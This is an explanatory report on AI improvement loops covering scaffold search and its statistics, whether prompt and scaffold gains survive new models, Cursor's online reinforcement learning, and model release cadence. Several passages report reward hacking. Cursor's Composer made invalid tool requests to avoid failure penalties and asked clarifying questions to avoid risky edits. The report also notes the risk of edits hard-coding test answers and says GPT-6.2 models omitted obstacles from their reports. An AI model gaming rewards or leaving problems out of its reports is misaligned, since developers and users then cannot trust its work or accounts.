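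The developer can reduce the number of runs by testing both versions on the same tasks and counting only the tasks where their results differ. If the edit fixes 6% of tasks and breaks 4%, the comparison needs about 1,950 tasks, or 3,900 runs, a fifth of the original number.

Another way is to test in stages. The Darwin Gödel Machine tried each new agent on 10 SWE-bench tasks, gave those that could still edit code another 50, and gave only the strongest a further 140. GEPA's first test uses three examples, so it takes little compute but is very weak. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, a useless edit would appear to improve the score about 34% of the time.

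A developer can also run a loop on weaker evidence and accept that some edits will be harmful. Keeping an archive of older versions makes this safer, but the developer still needs a reliable test at the end to measure how much the whole search improved the system.

### Overfitting to the test tasks

Picking the highest score from many candidates favours lucky ones. If 60 equally good scaffolds each had a 50% chance of passing any task and attempted 89 tasks once, the best score would be about 62% on average. Real benchmarks contain many tasks that a model almost always passes or almost always fails, so luck affects their scores less, but it could still easily account for a lead of 1.7 points.

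Rerunning the winning scaffold on the same tasks would expose this kind of luck, but it would not show whether the scaffold is better only at those tasks. Lee and colleagues checked for such specialisation by inspecting the winning code and searching it for text specific to particular tasks, which can catch copied answers but not subtler specialisation.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that diagnosed failures could see the official tests for the task, which might have encouraged edits that hard-coded the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs. Testing on new tasks gave stronger evidence against it. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%.

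Held-out tasks give less protection if they resemble the search tasks too closely. One of GEPA's benchmarks tests whether a model can obey constraints such as mentioning a word at least three times. The final test used kinds of constraint absent from the training and validation examples. For Qwen3 8B, a variant of GEPA that also merges prompts chose the prompt with the best validation score, but that prompt lowered the final test score from 36.9% to 28.2%.

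Some newer systems try to prevent overfitting during the search as well. *HarnessCompass* (2026) allows only edits that are not task-specific and runs each search task several times. *SoL-Pi* (2026) keeps its final tasks apart from the search and cites earlier work in which scaffold-search methods made only limited gains on held-out tasks.

A small benchmark is hard to split into search and test sets. Lee and colleagues kept Terminal-Bench 2.0 whole because they thought a smaller search set would give the agent too little to learn from. A holdout of 30 tasks would also have been a poor test, because with one attempt at each and a pass rate near 75%, its score would have a standard error of about 8 points, several times the gain they were trying to confirm. More attempts would reduce the randomness in each task's result, but finding out whether the gain extends beyond those 30 tasks would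 require testing on more tasks.

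## How much of a prompt or scaffold gain survives the next model

A scaffold that works well on new tasks may still lose its value when a new model arrives. Many parts of a scaffold compensate for a model's weaknesses. If a model stops following its plan halfway through a job, a developer can have it write the plan to a file and reread it. Once a new model follows its plan unaided, the file adds nothing, though rereading it still takes time and costs money. The scaffold then gives the new model a smaller gain than it gave the old one.

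Measuring how much of that advantage survives requires testing both the old and new models with and without the same scaffold. Suppose a prompt raises the old model's score from 60% to 70% and the new model's from 80% to 82%. A fifth of the gain in points has survived. But the new model had fewer errors left to fix, so it also helps to compare the share of errors the prompt removed, which fell from 25% to 10%.

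### How an Anthropic engineer took a scaffold apart

An engineer at Anthropic has described maintaining a coding scaffold through three models. The earliest version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as a long job filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, did not fix this. The scaffold therefore used context resets, which ended the session and gave a fresh agent a written handover. Resets worked, but they made the scaffold slower, more expensive and more complicated. The tendency to wrap up early was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineer dropped the resets and used compaction for long sessions.

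For Opus 4.5, the engineer built a scaffold of three agents. A planner expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the application in "sprints", one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application after each sprint and reported faults. The engineer tested the scaffold by requesting a program for making retro video games. Opus 4.5 on its own produced one whose game characters didn't respond to the controls. With the scaffold, it produced one whose games worked, but the run cost more than 20 times as much.

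The engineer then tried to simplify the scaffold. Cutting it back drastically made the results worse, and the engineer couldn't tell which missing part was responsible, so they switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. The new model could build for more than two hours without having the job split into sprints, so the sprints were no longer needed.

The planner stayed because, without it, Opus 4.6 started coding before working out a specification and built applications with fewer features. The evaluator stayed too, but it now checked the work at the end of the build. It had become a waste of money on jobs that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still found serious gaps on harder ones. In a music program, for example, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

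The engineer also added new instructions for building AI agents into the applications, because the subject was too recent for Claude's training data to cover well. These instructions will presumably become unnecessary too.

This evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few applications. The engineer gives no scores for Opus 4.6 with and without sprints on a fixed set of tasks, so the account explains how part of a scaffold can stop being useful but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

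### The same prompts on older and newer models

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, did collect all four scores. They gave three pairs of older and newer models a plain request and four more elaborate prompts for writing Python functions from real software projects. They used tests to check whether each function worked. After exclusions they had 195 tasks, and they ran every prompt three times.

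The entries below give the average change in the number of correct functions compared with the plain request, first for the older model in each pair and then for the newer one.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 → GPT-4o | Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | Mistral 7B → Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples | +10% → +3% | −6% → +2% | +11% → +12% |
| "Think step by step" | −1% → −2% | −3% → −1% | +10% → −4% |
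| Sound and faulty explanations | +8% → +9% | −5% → +6% | +7% → +12% |
| Reasoning written as code | −7% → −3% | 0% → −2% | +8% → −4% |

The clearest case of a gain that did not survive is the instruction to reason step by step, which helped Mistral 7B but hurt Mistral Large. However, Mistral Large is about 17 times as large, so the change may be due to size. In the Qwen pair, where both models are the same size, examples and contrasting explanations hurt the older model and helped the newer one.

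Rudyk and colleagues' figures don't fit well with their suggestion that newer GPT models can do unaided what older ones needed elaborate prompts to do. With the plain request, GPT-4o solved about 83 tasks and GPT-3.5 about 82. With examples added, GPT-4o solved 85 and GPT-3.5 solved 90. If GPT-4o no longer needed the examples, its score without them should have been closer to 90.

The fall from 10% to 3% also amounts to only about six tasks, and Rudyk and colleagues report no significance tests. Their study partly repeats an earlier one that used the same plain and two-example prompts with GPT-4o. In the earlier results, the benefit of examples on the same 195 tasks was about 8%, which would leave most of the 10% gain intact.

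Another experiment suggests that a prompt can lose all its value on a newer model. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested OpenAI models on school-level maths problems with a plain question, a request to think step by step, and a stricter prompt that also banned common sense and outside knowledge. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88% with the plain question, 93% with the step-by-step request and 97% with the strict prompt. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 96.36% with the step-by-step request but 94.00% with the strict prompt, the same as with the plain question.

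Prompting for step-by-step reasoning removed nearly the same share of errors from both models, 42% for GPT-4o and 39% for GPT-5. The strict prompt removed 75% of GPT-4o's errors but, on balance, none of GPT-5's.

Khan's examples show how the same rule could help one model and harm the other. One problem gave the number of gift bags needed per *invited* guest, which already accounted for no-shows. GPT-4o adjusted for no-shows a second time when it reasoned freely, but not under the strict prompt. Another problem described a lemonade stand that sold cups for $2 on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5 labelled the phrase ambiguous and gave no total.

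The evidence for the earlier benefit is weak, since a lead of four problems in 100 could easily be luck. The evidence for the later deficit of 31 problems in 1,317 is stronger, but Khan ran each prompt only once per problem. There is also some doubt about which model he tested, because he identifies GPT-5 by a model name dated October 2024, about ten months before OpenAI released it.

The formula for accumulated scaffold gains assumed that a fixed share survives each model replacement. In these two experiments, the share ranged from below zero to above one, depending on the prompt and the pair of models. A developer can't predict the share and has to test the old prompt on the new model.

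### Whether stronger models gain less

If scaffolds mostly make up for a model's weaknesses, strong models should gain less from them than weak ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* by Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by having five AI models build scaffolds for a weak model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what people in a story know, believe or want. The models building the scaffolds could see 5% of the questions.

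On average, scaffolds raised the weak model's accuracy from 48.8% to 75.0% and the strong model's from 76.1% to 87.1%. The strong model gained less than half as many points, but scaffolds removed a similar share of each model's errors (51% for the weak model and 46% for the strong one).

Almost all of the strong model's gain came from one benchmark, BigToM, where it started at 49%, about the same as the weak model. The scaffolds raised the strong model's score on BigToM by 42 points and the weak model's by 39. On the two benchmarks where the strong model already did best, its average score fell slightly. Across 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, the scaffold lowered the strong model's score in nine and the weak model's in none. How often a model failed at the particular task predicted its gain, and general strength mattered mainly because it meant fewer failures.

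The builders made a new scaffold for each model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to an old scaffold after a model upgrade. The two models also come from different companies.

A larger comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), suggests the opposite. Starace tested five current models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks for AI assistants. One scaffold was a simple loop, one planned before acting, and one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for the most capable models.

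On the harder tasks, the gap between each model's best and worst scaffolds was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, at 28 points. It was 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. On the easier tasks, the gap for Opus was only 3 points. The Anthropic engineer similarly found the evaluator useless on tasks well within the model's ability and valuable on those near its limit.

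The 28-point gap needs some discounting. It excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. Starace ran the models with their reasoning modes switched off, which may have made a planning scaffold more useful. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so some of the gap may not come from planning.

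METR found much smaller differences in February 2026 when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It measured time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

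METR had also seen no major advantage for Claude Code with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this result doesn't show that strong models have outgrown elaborate scaffolds. A more likely explanation is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, even though there was no user.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a set of agent benchmarks, most of which compared a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. The researchers estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold saving equals about two years of progress. On GAIA, though, the same switch helped some models and hurt others.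 Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted and that their data can't show how scaffold effects change over time.

### A gain that carried over to a stronger model

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence that a scaffold feature can keep its value. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and scores depend on how few moves a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% under one scaffold and 99.9% under another.

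The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. The two headline scores came from runs with different reasoning-effort settings, but with both at maximum, the model still scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, and the adapter run cost a third less.

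In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features raised the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol played the public games and Astra a restricted set, so the sizes of their gains aren't comparable. But the features clearly still helped Astra, a much stronger model.

The reason seems to be that OpenAI trains its models with these features. The models learn to build on their earlier private reasoning and to continue from summaries. Without that reasoning, Sol had to work out each game again on every move. Training a model to rely on a scaffold feature can therefore make the feature more useful.

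The size of the gain also depends on which setup is taken as the starting point. The same 36-point difference at maximum effort can be described as a gain from adding memory features to the Standard harness or as a loss from removing them from OpenAI's normal settings. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it.

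Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates the progress from one model to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press coverage, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, so about 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain came from changing the scaffold and the effort setting.

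### Which parts last

One way to predict whether a gain will last is to ask whether training could replace the part of the prompt or scaffold that produced it. Training cannot tell a model what a company's database contains this morning or give it permission to write to a server. Running a test shows whether code works, which a model could otherwise only predict. This suggests that gains from tools, data access, tests and permissions should last. Gains from instructions to reason carefully and from schemes for splitting up a job should disappear, because a model could learn that behaviour in training.

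Some of the evidence fits. The Anthropic engineer's sprints and Khan's strict rules both stopped helping with newer models. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, scaffolds for the weak model scored higher when they answered more of the questions with ordinary code. But scaffolds that forced the model to reason step by step scored less than one point higher than those that didn't.

Other results don't fit this division. Opus 4.6 still needed the engineer's planner, even though it organised the work much as the sprints did. Contrasting explanations, a reasoning aid, helped GPT-4o as much as GPT-3.5. Context resets and compaction both deal with limited memory, but only compaction lasted. The evaluator tested running software, yet it still became less useful because the new model made fewer mistakes for it to find.

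The gain from ordinary code can also disappear when the model improves. A program that answers a question without calling the model scores the same whichever model a developer installs. If the program gets 95% right, it adds 45 percentage points to a model that gets 50% right and nothing to a model that also gets 95% right.

The evidence that gains from tools and permissions last from one model to the next is mostly indirect. Scaffold comparisons usually give tools to both sides, so they don't measure the value of having them. Few researchers would test an agent without the file access its task requires, because it would obviously fail.

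Access to somewhere to run code probably stays useful for longer than any particular tool. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra had a place to run code and wrote its own software for each game, including a maze solver and a program that modelled moving guards. A developer would not have needed to supply the maze solver, but Astra still needed somewhere to run it. METR's results are consistent with this. Codex has a more sophisticated file-editing tool than METR's simple loop, but its overall design showed no measurable benefit.

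### How an expired scaffold can leave a gain behind

A scaffold can also help the next model by producing its training data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hard tasks with reliable tests, and the current model solves 100 of them alone and 300 with a scaffold. The developer keeps the records of the 300 successful attempts, removes the scaffold's instructions from them and trains the next model on the rest. At least 200 of these records solve tasks that the old model didn't solve alone. If the new model learns to solve such tasks without the instructions, the developer can delete those instructions from the scaffold and keep their benefit in the model's weights.

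Testing the old scaffold on the new model would then show no gain. To measure what the scaffold contributed, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one on records made with the scaffold and one on records made without it, and test both without the scaffold. The result would also depend on the tests used to select the records. If bad solutions pass those tests, the developer will train the next model on them too.

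Developers can also train a model inside the scaffold, rewarding it when it succeeds. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, so that the two improve together. They noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, but say their analysis can't show whether joint training was the cause. A model trained this way would still need the scaffold because it would have learned to work with it, as OpenAI's models have learned to work with retained reasoning.

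Both routes are open mainly to the model's developer. An outside company that builds a scaffold around someone else's model can't put what it has learned into the next version's weights unless the developer trains on the company's records. Gundlach and colleagues add that the company's scaffold might even work less well with each new release, if the developer has trained the model to suit a different scaffold.

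## Post-training and model releases: loops of hours to months

Post-training changes a model's weights, so a cycle takes longer than editing a prompt. But it starts from an existing model, which avoids the months of pretraining. A company can retrain a model already in its product and release the new version the same day. A new flagship model needs much more training and testing, which can take months.

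### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing bugs. Its staff collect faulty programs and put each one in an *environment*, a simulated computer where the model can read files and run commands. They also write a *grader*, software that gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to the rewards for those attempts. This process repeats many times with the updated model, while software saves checkpoints.

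The last checkpoint isn't always the best, because training on bugs may have made the model worse at other work. The company therefore compares checkpoints on many kinds of task, and software can do part of this comparison by itself. The company then runs safety tests on the chosen checkpoint, along with regression tests to find things the previous model did better. If the results are good enough, the company deploys the checkpoint.

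Developers can sometimes partly make up for a fault in a model's weights with a quick change to the scaffold instead of more training. In two tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), the company added instructions to Codex that made these omissions less common.

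AI already does much of the work in this cycle. The model produces the attempts, software or another model can grade them, and coding agents can help write environments and manage training runs. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement. According to Infobae, OpenAI explains the rating by saying that the model speeds up AI research about as much as giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer would.

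People still have to balance one improvement against another. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* estimates that more than 90% of the challenge of good post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. It argues that agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. The 90% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and better agents could make it obsolete.

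Which step takes longest depends on the tasks. People may need weeks to build environments, but they can do it during an earlier training run. Attempts are harder to generate in advance because each update needs attempts from the latest model. If an agent takes two hours per task and training makes 200 updates in sequence, the attempts alone take 400 hours, or about 17 days, even if thousands run in parallel.

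Developers can shorten this step by running the model more efficiently. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, from the coding-agent company Cognition, reports that using less precise numbers to generate attempts raised throughput two to three times. Cognition also had to change the training algorithm, because the less precise model gave slightly different probabilities from the model being trained. This kind of speedup helps less when an agent spends most of its two hours waiting for programs to run.

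### Retraining on live use

The fastest well-documented cycles come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor retrains Tab on whether users accept its suggestions. This is *online reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from its results while people use it.

Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so roughly 25 to 33 million arrived during an average cycle.

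The reward has to discourage bad suggestions without discouraging all suggestions. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the opportunity to make other suggestions elsewhere in the code.

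The training algorithm changes the weights, θ, in the direction that raises the average reward, J. The policy gradient theorem gives that direction:

∇J(θ) = E[∇log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here π(a|s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, R is the reward, and E is an average over many situations and actions. The update shifts the weights to make actions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

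The formula works only if the actions come from the model that the algorithm is updating. After an update, the old records come from a slightly different model. Cursor must deploy the new checkpoint to collect fresh records, so deployment speed limits training speed.

The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work, and the gain came from showing fewer that they would reject. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 25 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

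*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) from users' sessions. It turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs its regression tests. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

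Cursor gave the retrained Composer 1.5 and the earlier version to different users to compare them. With the retrained version, the proportion of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles the retraining took. If it ran continuously for a week, or about 33 cycles, the proportion of edits kept would have risen by an average of about 0.07% per cycle.

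Live use makes small gains like this much cheaper to detect. If users previously kept 80% of edits, they would keep 81.8% after a 2.28% rise. Confirming that rise would take about 7,300 edits from each version, by the formula used earlier for scaffold tests. That many test runs would cost about $85,000 at SWE-bench prices, whereas Cursor's users supply the results as they work. The number of edits needed would be somewhat higher, because edits by the same user aren't independent.

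But the model can learn to exploit any flaw in the reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. Without a correction, it would have edited code far less often. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

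Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the work, but they acknowledge that this depends on whether the reward captures what users want. In the case of the clarifying questions, the reward didn't, and retraining every five hours would have made the problem worse until somebody intervened.

The loop also has limited ability to speed itself up. Each checkpoint produces the data for the next update, but a better checkpoint doesn't necessarily make that update larger. Longer tasks may even slow the loop. Users currently respond to most edits within an hour, but an agent working in the background might wait several hours for a reaction. That reaction would be more informative, since the user would be judging a finished job.

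### Why a flagship takes longer

Even Cursor makes its larger improvements through longer rounds of training. Composer 2 came out in March 2026 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*), and Composer 2.5 followed on the same pretrained base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor attributes Composer 2.5's improvement to more training, harder tasks, more complex environments and new learning methods. Retraining on users' reactions could not have replaced all of this, because users mostly give the agent work they already expect it to handle.

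A flagship model also has to serve many kinds of users. Better coding doesn't help a lawyer much if the model gets worse at reading contracts. Forethought estimates that post-training takes much less time than training a new leading model, but gives no figure for a full run.

Safety testing adds to the work of releasing a model. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry and, according to Infobae, released them with stricter safeguards. A laboratory that changed such a model every five hours would have to repeat its safety tests each time or rely on much faster ones.

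The gains from this slower work are hard to separate from other progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. That timing suggests post-training contributed, but can't show how much of the extra 7 points a year came from it.

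### How often new models appear

Epoch AI counted 17 successive leaders on the index between February 2024 and June 2026, or a new one about every seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Some of these changes were tiny. GPT-5 took the lead in August 2025 with a score of 150.0 and lost it 61 days later to GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 and cost 12 times as much per token. The half-point gap was far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it required statistically significant differences.

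OpenAI's releases are similarly spaced. The dates below come from Epoch AI and OpenAI's list, and include only the first model released under each version number.

| Model | Release date | Days since previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
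| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

The mean and median are both 56 days, and the intervals show no steady trend towards faster releases.

After GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released more models at shorter intervals. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The two GPT-6.2 models were out by 25 November. That makes five release dates in at most 83 days, or about one every 17 days, though customers waited nearly 12 weeks for the next version of Astra.

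Anthropic's average gap between releases depends just as much on which models are counted. It released ten models, on average 37 days apart, from Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 to Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). The gaps between Opus models in that period were 111, 73, 70 and 42 days, an average of 74.

Anthropic then updated its more powerful Fable line at about the same pace. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, an average gap of about 77 days. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic released other models in between, including Claude Haiku 5.5 in October.

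### What release dates leave out

Release dates depend partly on commercial and political decisions. All eight OpenAI models in the table came out on a Thursday, which would be unlikely if release dates depended only on when training finished. The 77-day gap before GPT-5.6 includes a delay that the US government requested on national security grounds (*OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release*, 2026). Pauses in training can also lengthen the gap between releases.

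Model names don't reliably indicate how much training took place. Composer 2 and 2.5 share a pretrained base. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. If we counted models by name, we would therefore count this one twice. We would also leave out Composer 2.5 if we counted only new bases.

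GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5 came out 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8. Unless the changes were very small, work on the two models in each pair must have overlapped, so neither gap measures cycle time.

A model can also start helping its developer before its release. A team of agents running an earlier version of Fable 5.2 rewrote an important production service at Anthropic in a different programming language. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new service starts about 26 times faster. Outsiders can't measure an improvement loop from release lists alone, because the lists don't show when staff first used each model for AI development.

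### What carries over to a new base model

Post-training gains last as long as the developer keeps building on the same base. Composer 2.5 could start from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, but a newly pretrained base would need its own post-training. Post-training improves a model by adjusting its numerical weights. A new model has different weights, and may arrange them differently, so a developer can't normally copy the adjustments across.

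Companies that fine-tune someone else's model can also lose access to their work. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 and o3 to shut down for developers on 11 December 2026, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that customers' fine-tuned versions stop working that day. Models can leave ChatGPT sooner after release, as with GPT-5.6, which was due to be removed on 23 December, after 167 days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it generally retires models "two generations back" to free computing power.

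The tasks and graders can be reused with a new base model because they are separate from the weights. A developer can give the new model the same faulty programs and check its repairs with the same tests. Interconnects points out that most reinforcement learning environments can also serve as evaluations. An old environment can therefore show whether the new model has lost an ability, at least if the developer hasn't trained the new model on it.

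Old tasks become less useful as models improve. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences in their rewards. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, it learns nothing. With eight independent attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A task that the model solves half the time produces both successes and failures in 99% of rounds. The share of such rounds falls to 34% when the model's success rate is 95%, and to 8% when it is 99%. A much stronger base model may therefore need harder tasks from the start.

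Graders don't lose their usefulness in this way. Both their faults and any repairs carry over to the next model. For example, Cursor's decision to penalise invalid tool requests can help future versions of Composer even after the current weights are no longer in use.

Developers can reuse only some of their user data when they train a new model. They can give the new model old requests, or use the old model's good answers as examples to imitate. But online reinforcement learning requires reactions to the new model's own answers, and users accepted or rejected the old model's answers, so developers have to collect new reactions.

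Methods and infrastructure can carry over even between quite different models. Cursor first used online reinforcement learning for Tab's short suggestions and later adapted it for Composer, which carries out whole tasks. Much of what carries over from post-training may therefore shorten the next cycle without raising the new model's initial score. A developer could measure this by training two copies of a new base model, one with the old tasks and graders and one without, and comparing how long each takes to match the old model.

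## Pretraining and new algorithms: loops of months

Changes to pretraining include new network designs, better selections of training data and new *optimisers*, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. They usually take longer to produce gains than changes to post-training, because a developer has to train a whole new model to use them.

### From an idea to a new model

Pretraining costs too much for researchers to try every idea at full size. They first test each idea on a small model, sometimes trained for only a few minutes, and check whether it lowers the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

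If the loss falls, researchers repeat the comparison on larger models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues ran such a test on models with up to 1.2 billion weights. Their largest runs used 193 billion tokens each, on hardware they describe as roughly equal to 12 Nvidia H100 chips. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one of these runs would take a little over three days if each chip managed 400 trillion operations a second. A scaling test needs many runs, so it can easily take weeks.

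Ideas that pass go into the next full training run. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put such a run at about three months and the gap between leading models at one to two years. Companies now release models far more often, but they rarely publish how long a full run took. After the run, the new model needs post-training and testing before it can help researchers with their next idea.

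Suppose the tests take one month, the full run three and post-training two. The cycle takes six months if the run starts as soon as the tests end. If the company starts a run only every six months, an idea waits three months on average for the next run, so the average cycle takes nine months. An AI that cut the tests from a month to a day would shorten that only to about eight months. It would also let the company test far more ideas before each run, so faster experiments mainly raise the gain per cycle.

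### Faster training code

If a change makes the training code faster without affecting what the model learns, a developer can in principle add it during a run instead of waiting for the next one.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has found improvements of this sort. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests score each version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). One of the programs was a rule for running a *kernel*, a low-level routine that performs one kind of calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training by cutting them into tiles, and the rule chooses the tile size. Experts had written the existing rule. The best size depends on the shapes of the grids and the chip's memory, among other things.

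AlphaEvolve searched for a better tiling rule by timing candidates on real chips. The search used half of the grid shapes Google had collected from the kernel's users, and the other half served as a final test. Since only the tiling changed, the kernel still performed the same multiplication.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to *AlphaEvolve*. A 23% speedup removes about 19% of the kernel's running time, so the two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training. If so, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only 5%. On a three-month run, a 1% cut saves about 22 hours. Engineers saved much more time, because a few days of automated search replaced several months of their work.

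The speedups in Anthropic's training-code test were much larger, at about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic warns that they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that they are not speedups of real training. A 52-fold speedup cuts running time by 98%, which is possible only if almost all of that time was avoidable. Google's experts had already tuned their kernel, so AlphaEvolve had much less avoidable time to remove.

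The test is better evidence of how the models compare with each other. On the same task, Opus 4 cut the running time by about two thirds, but its program was still about 17 times slower than Mythos Preview's.

### Automated experiments

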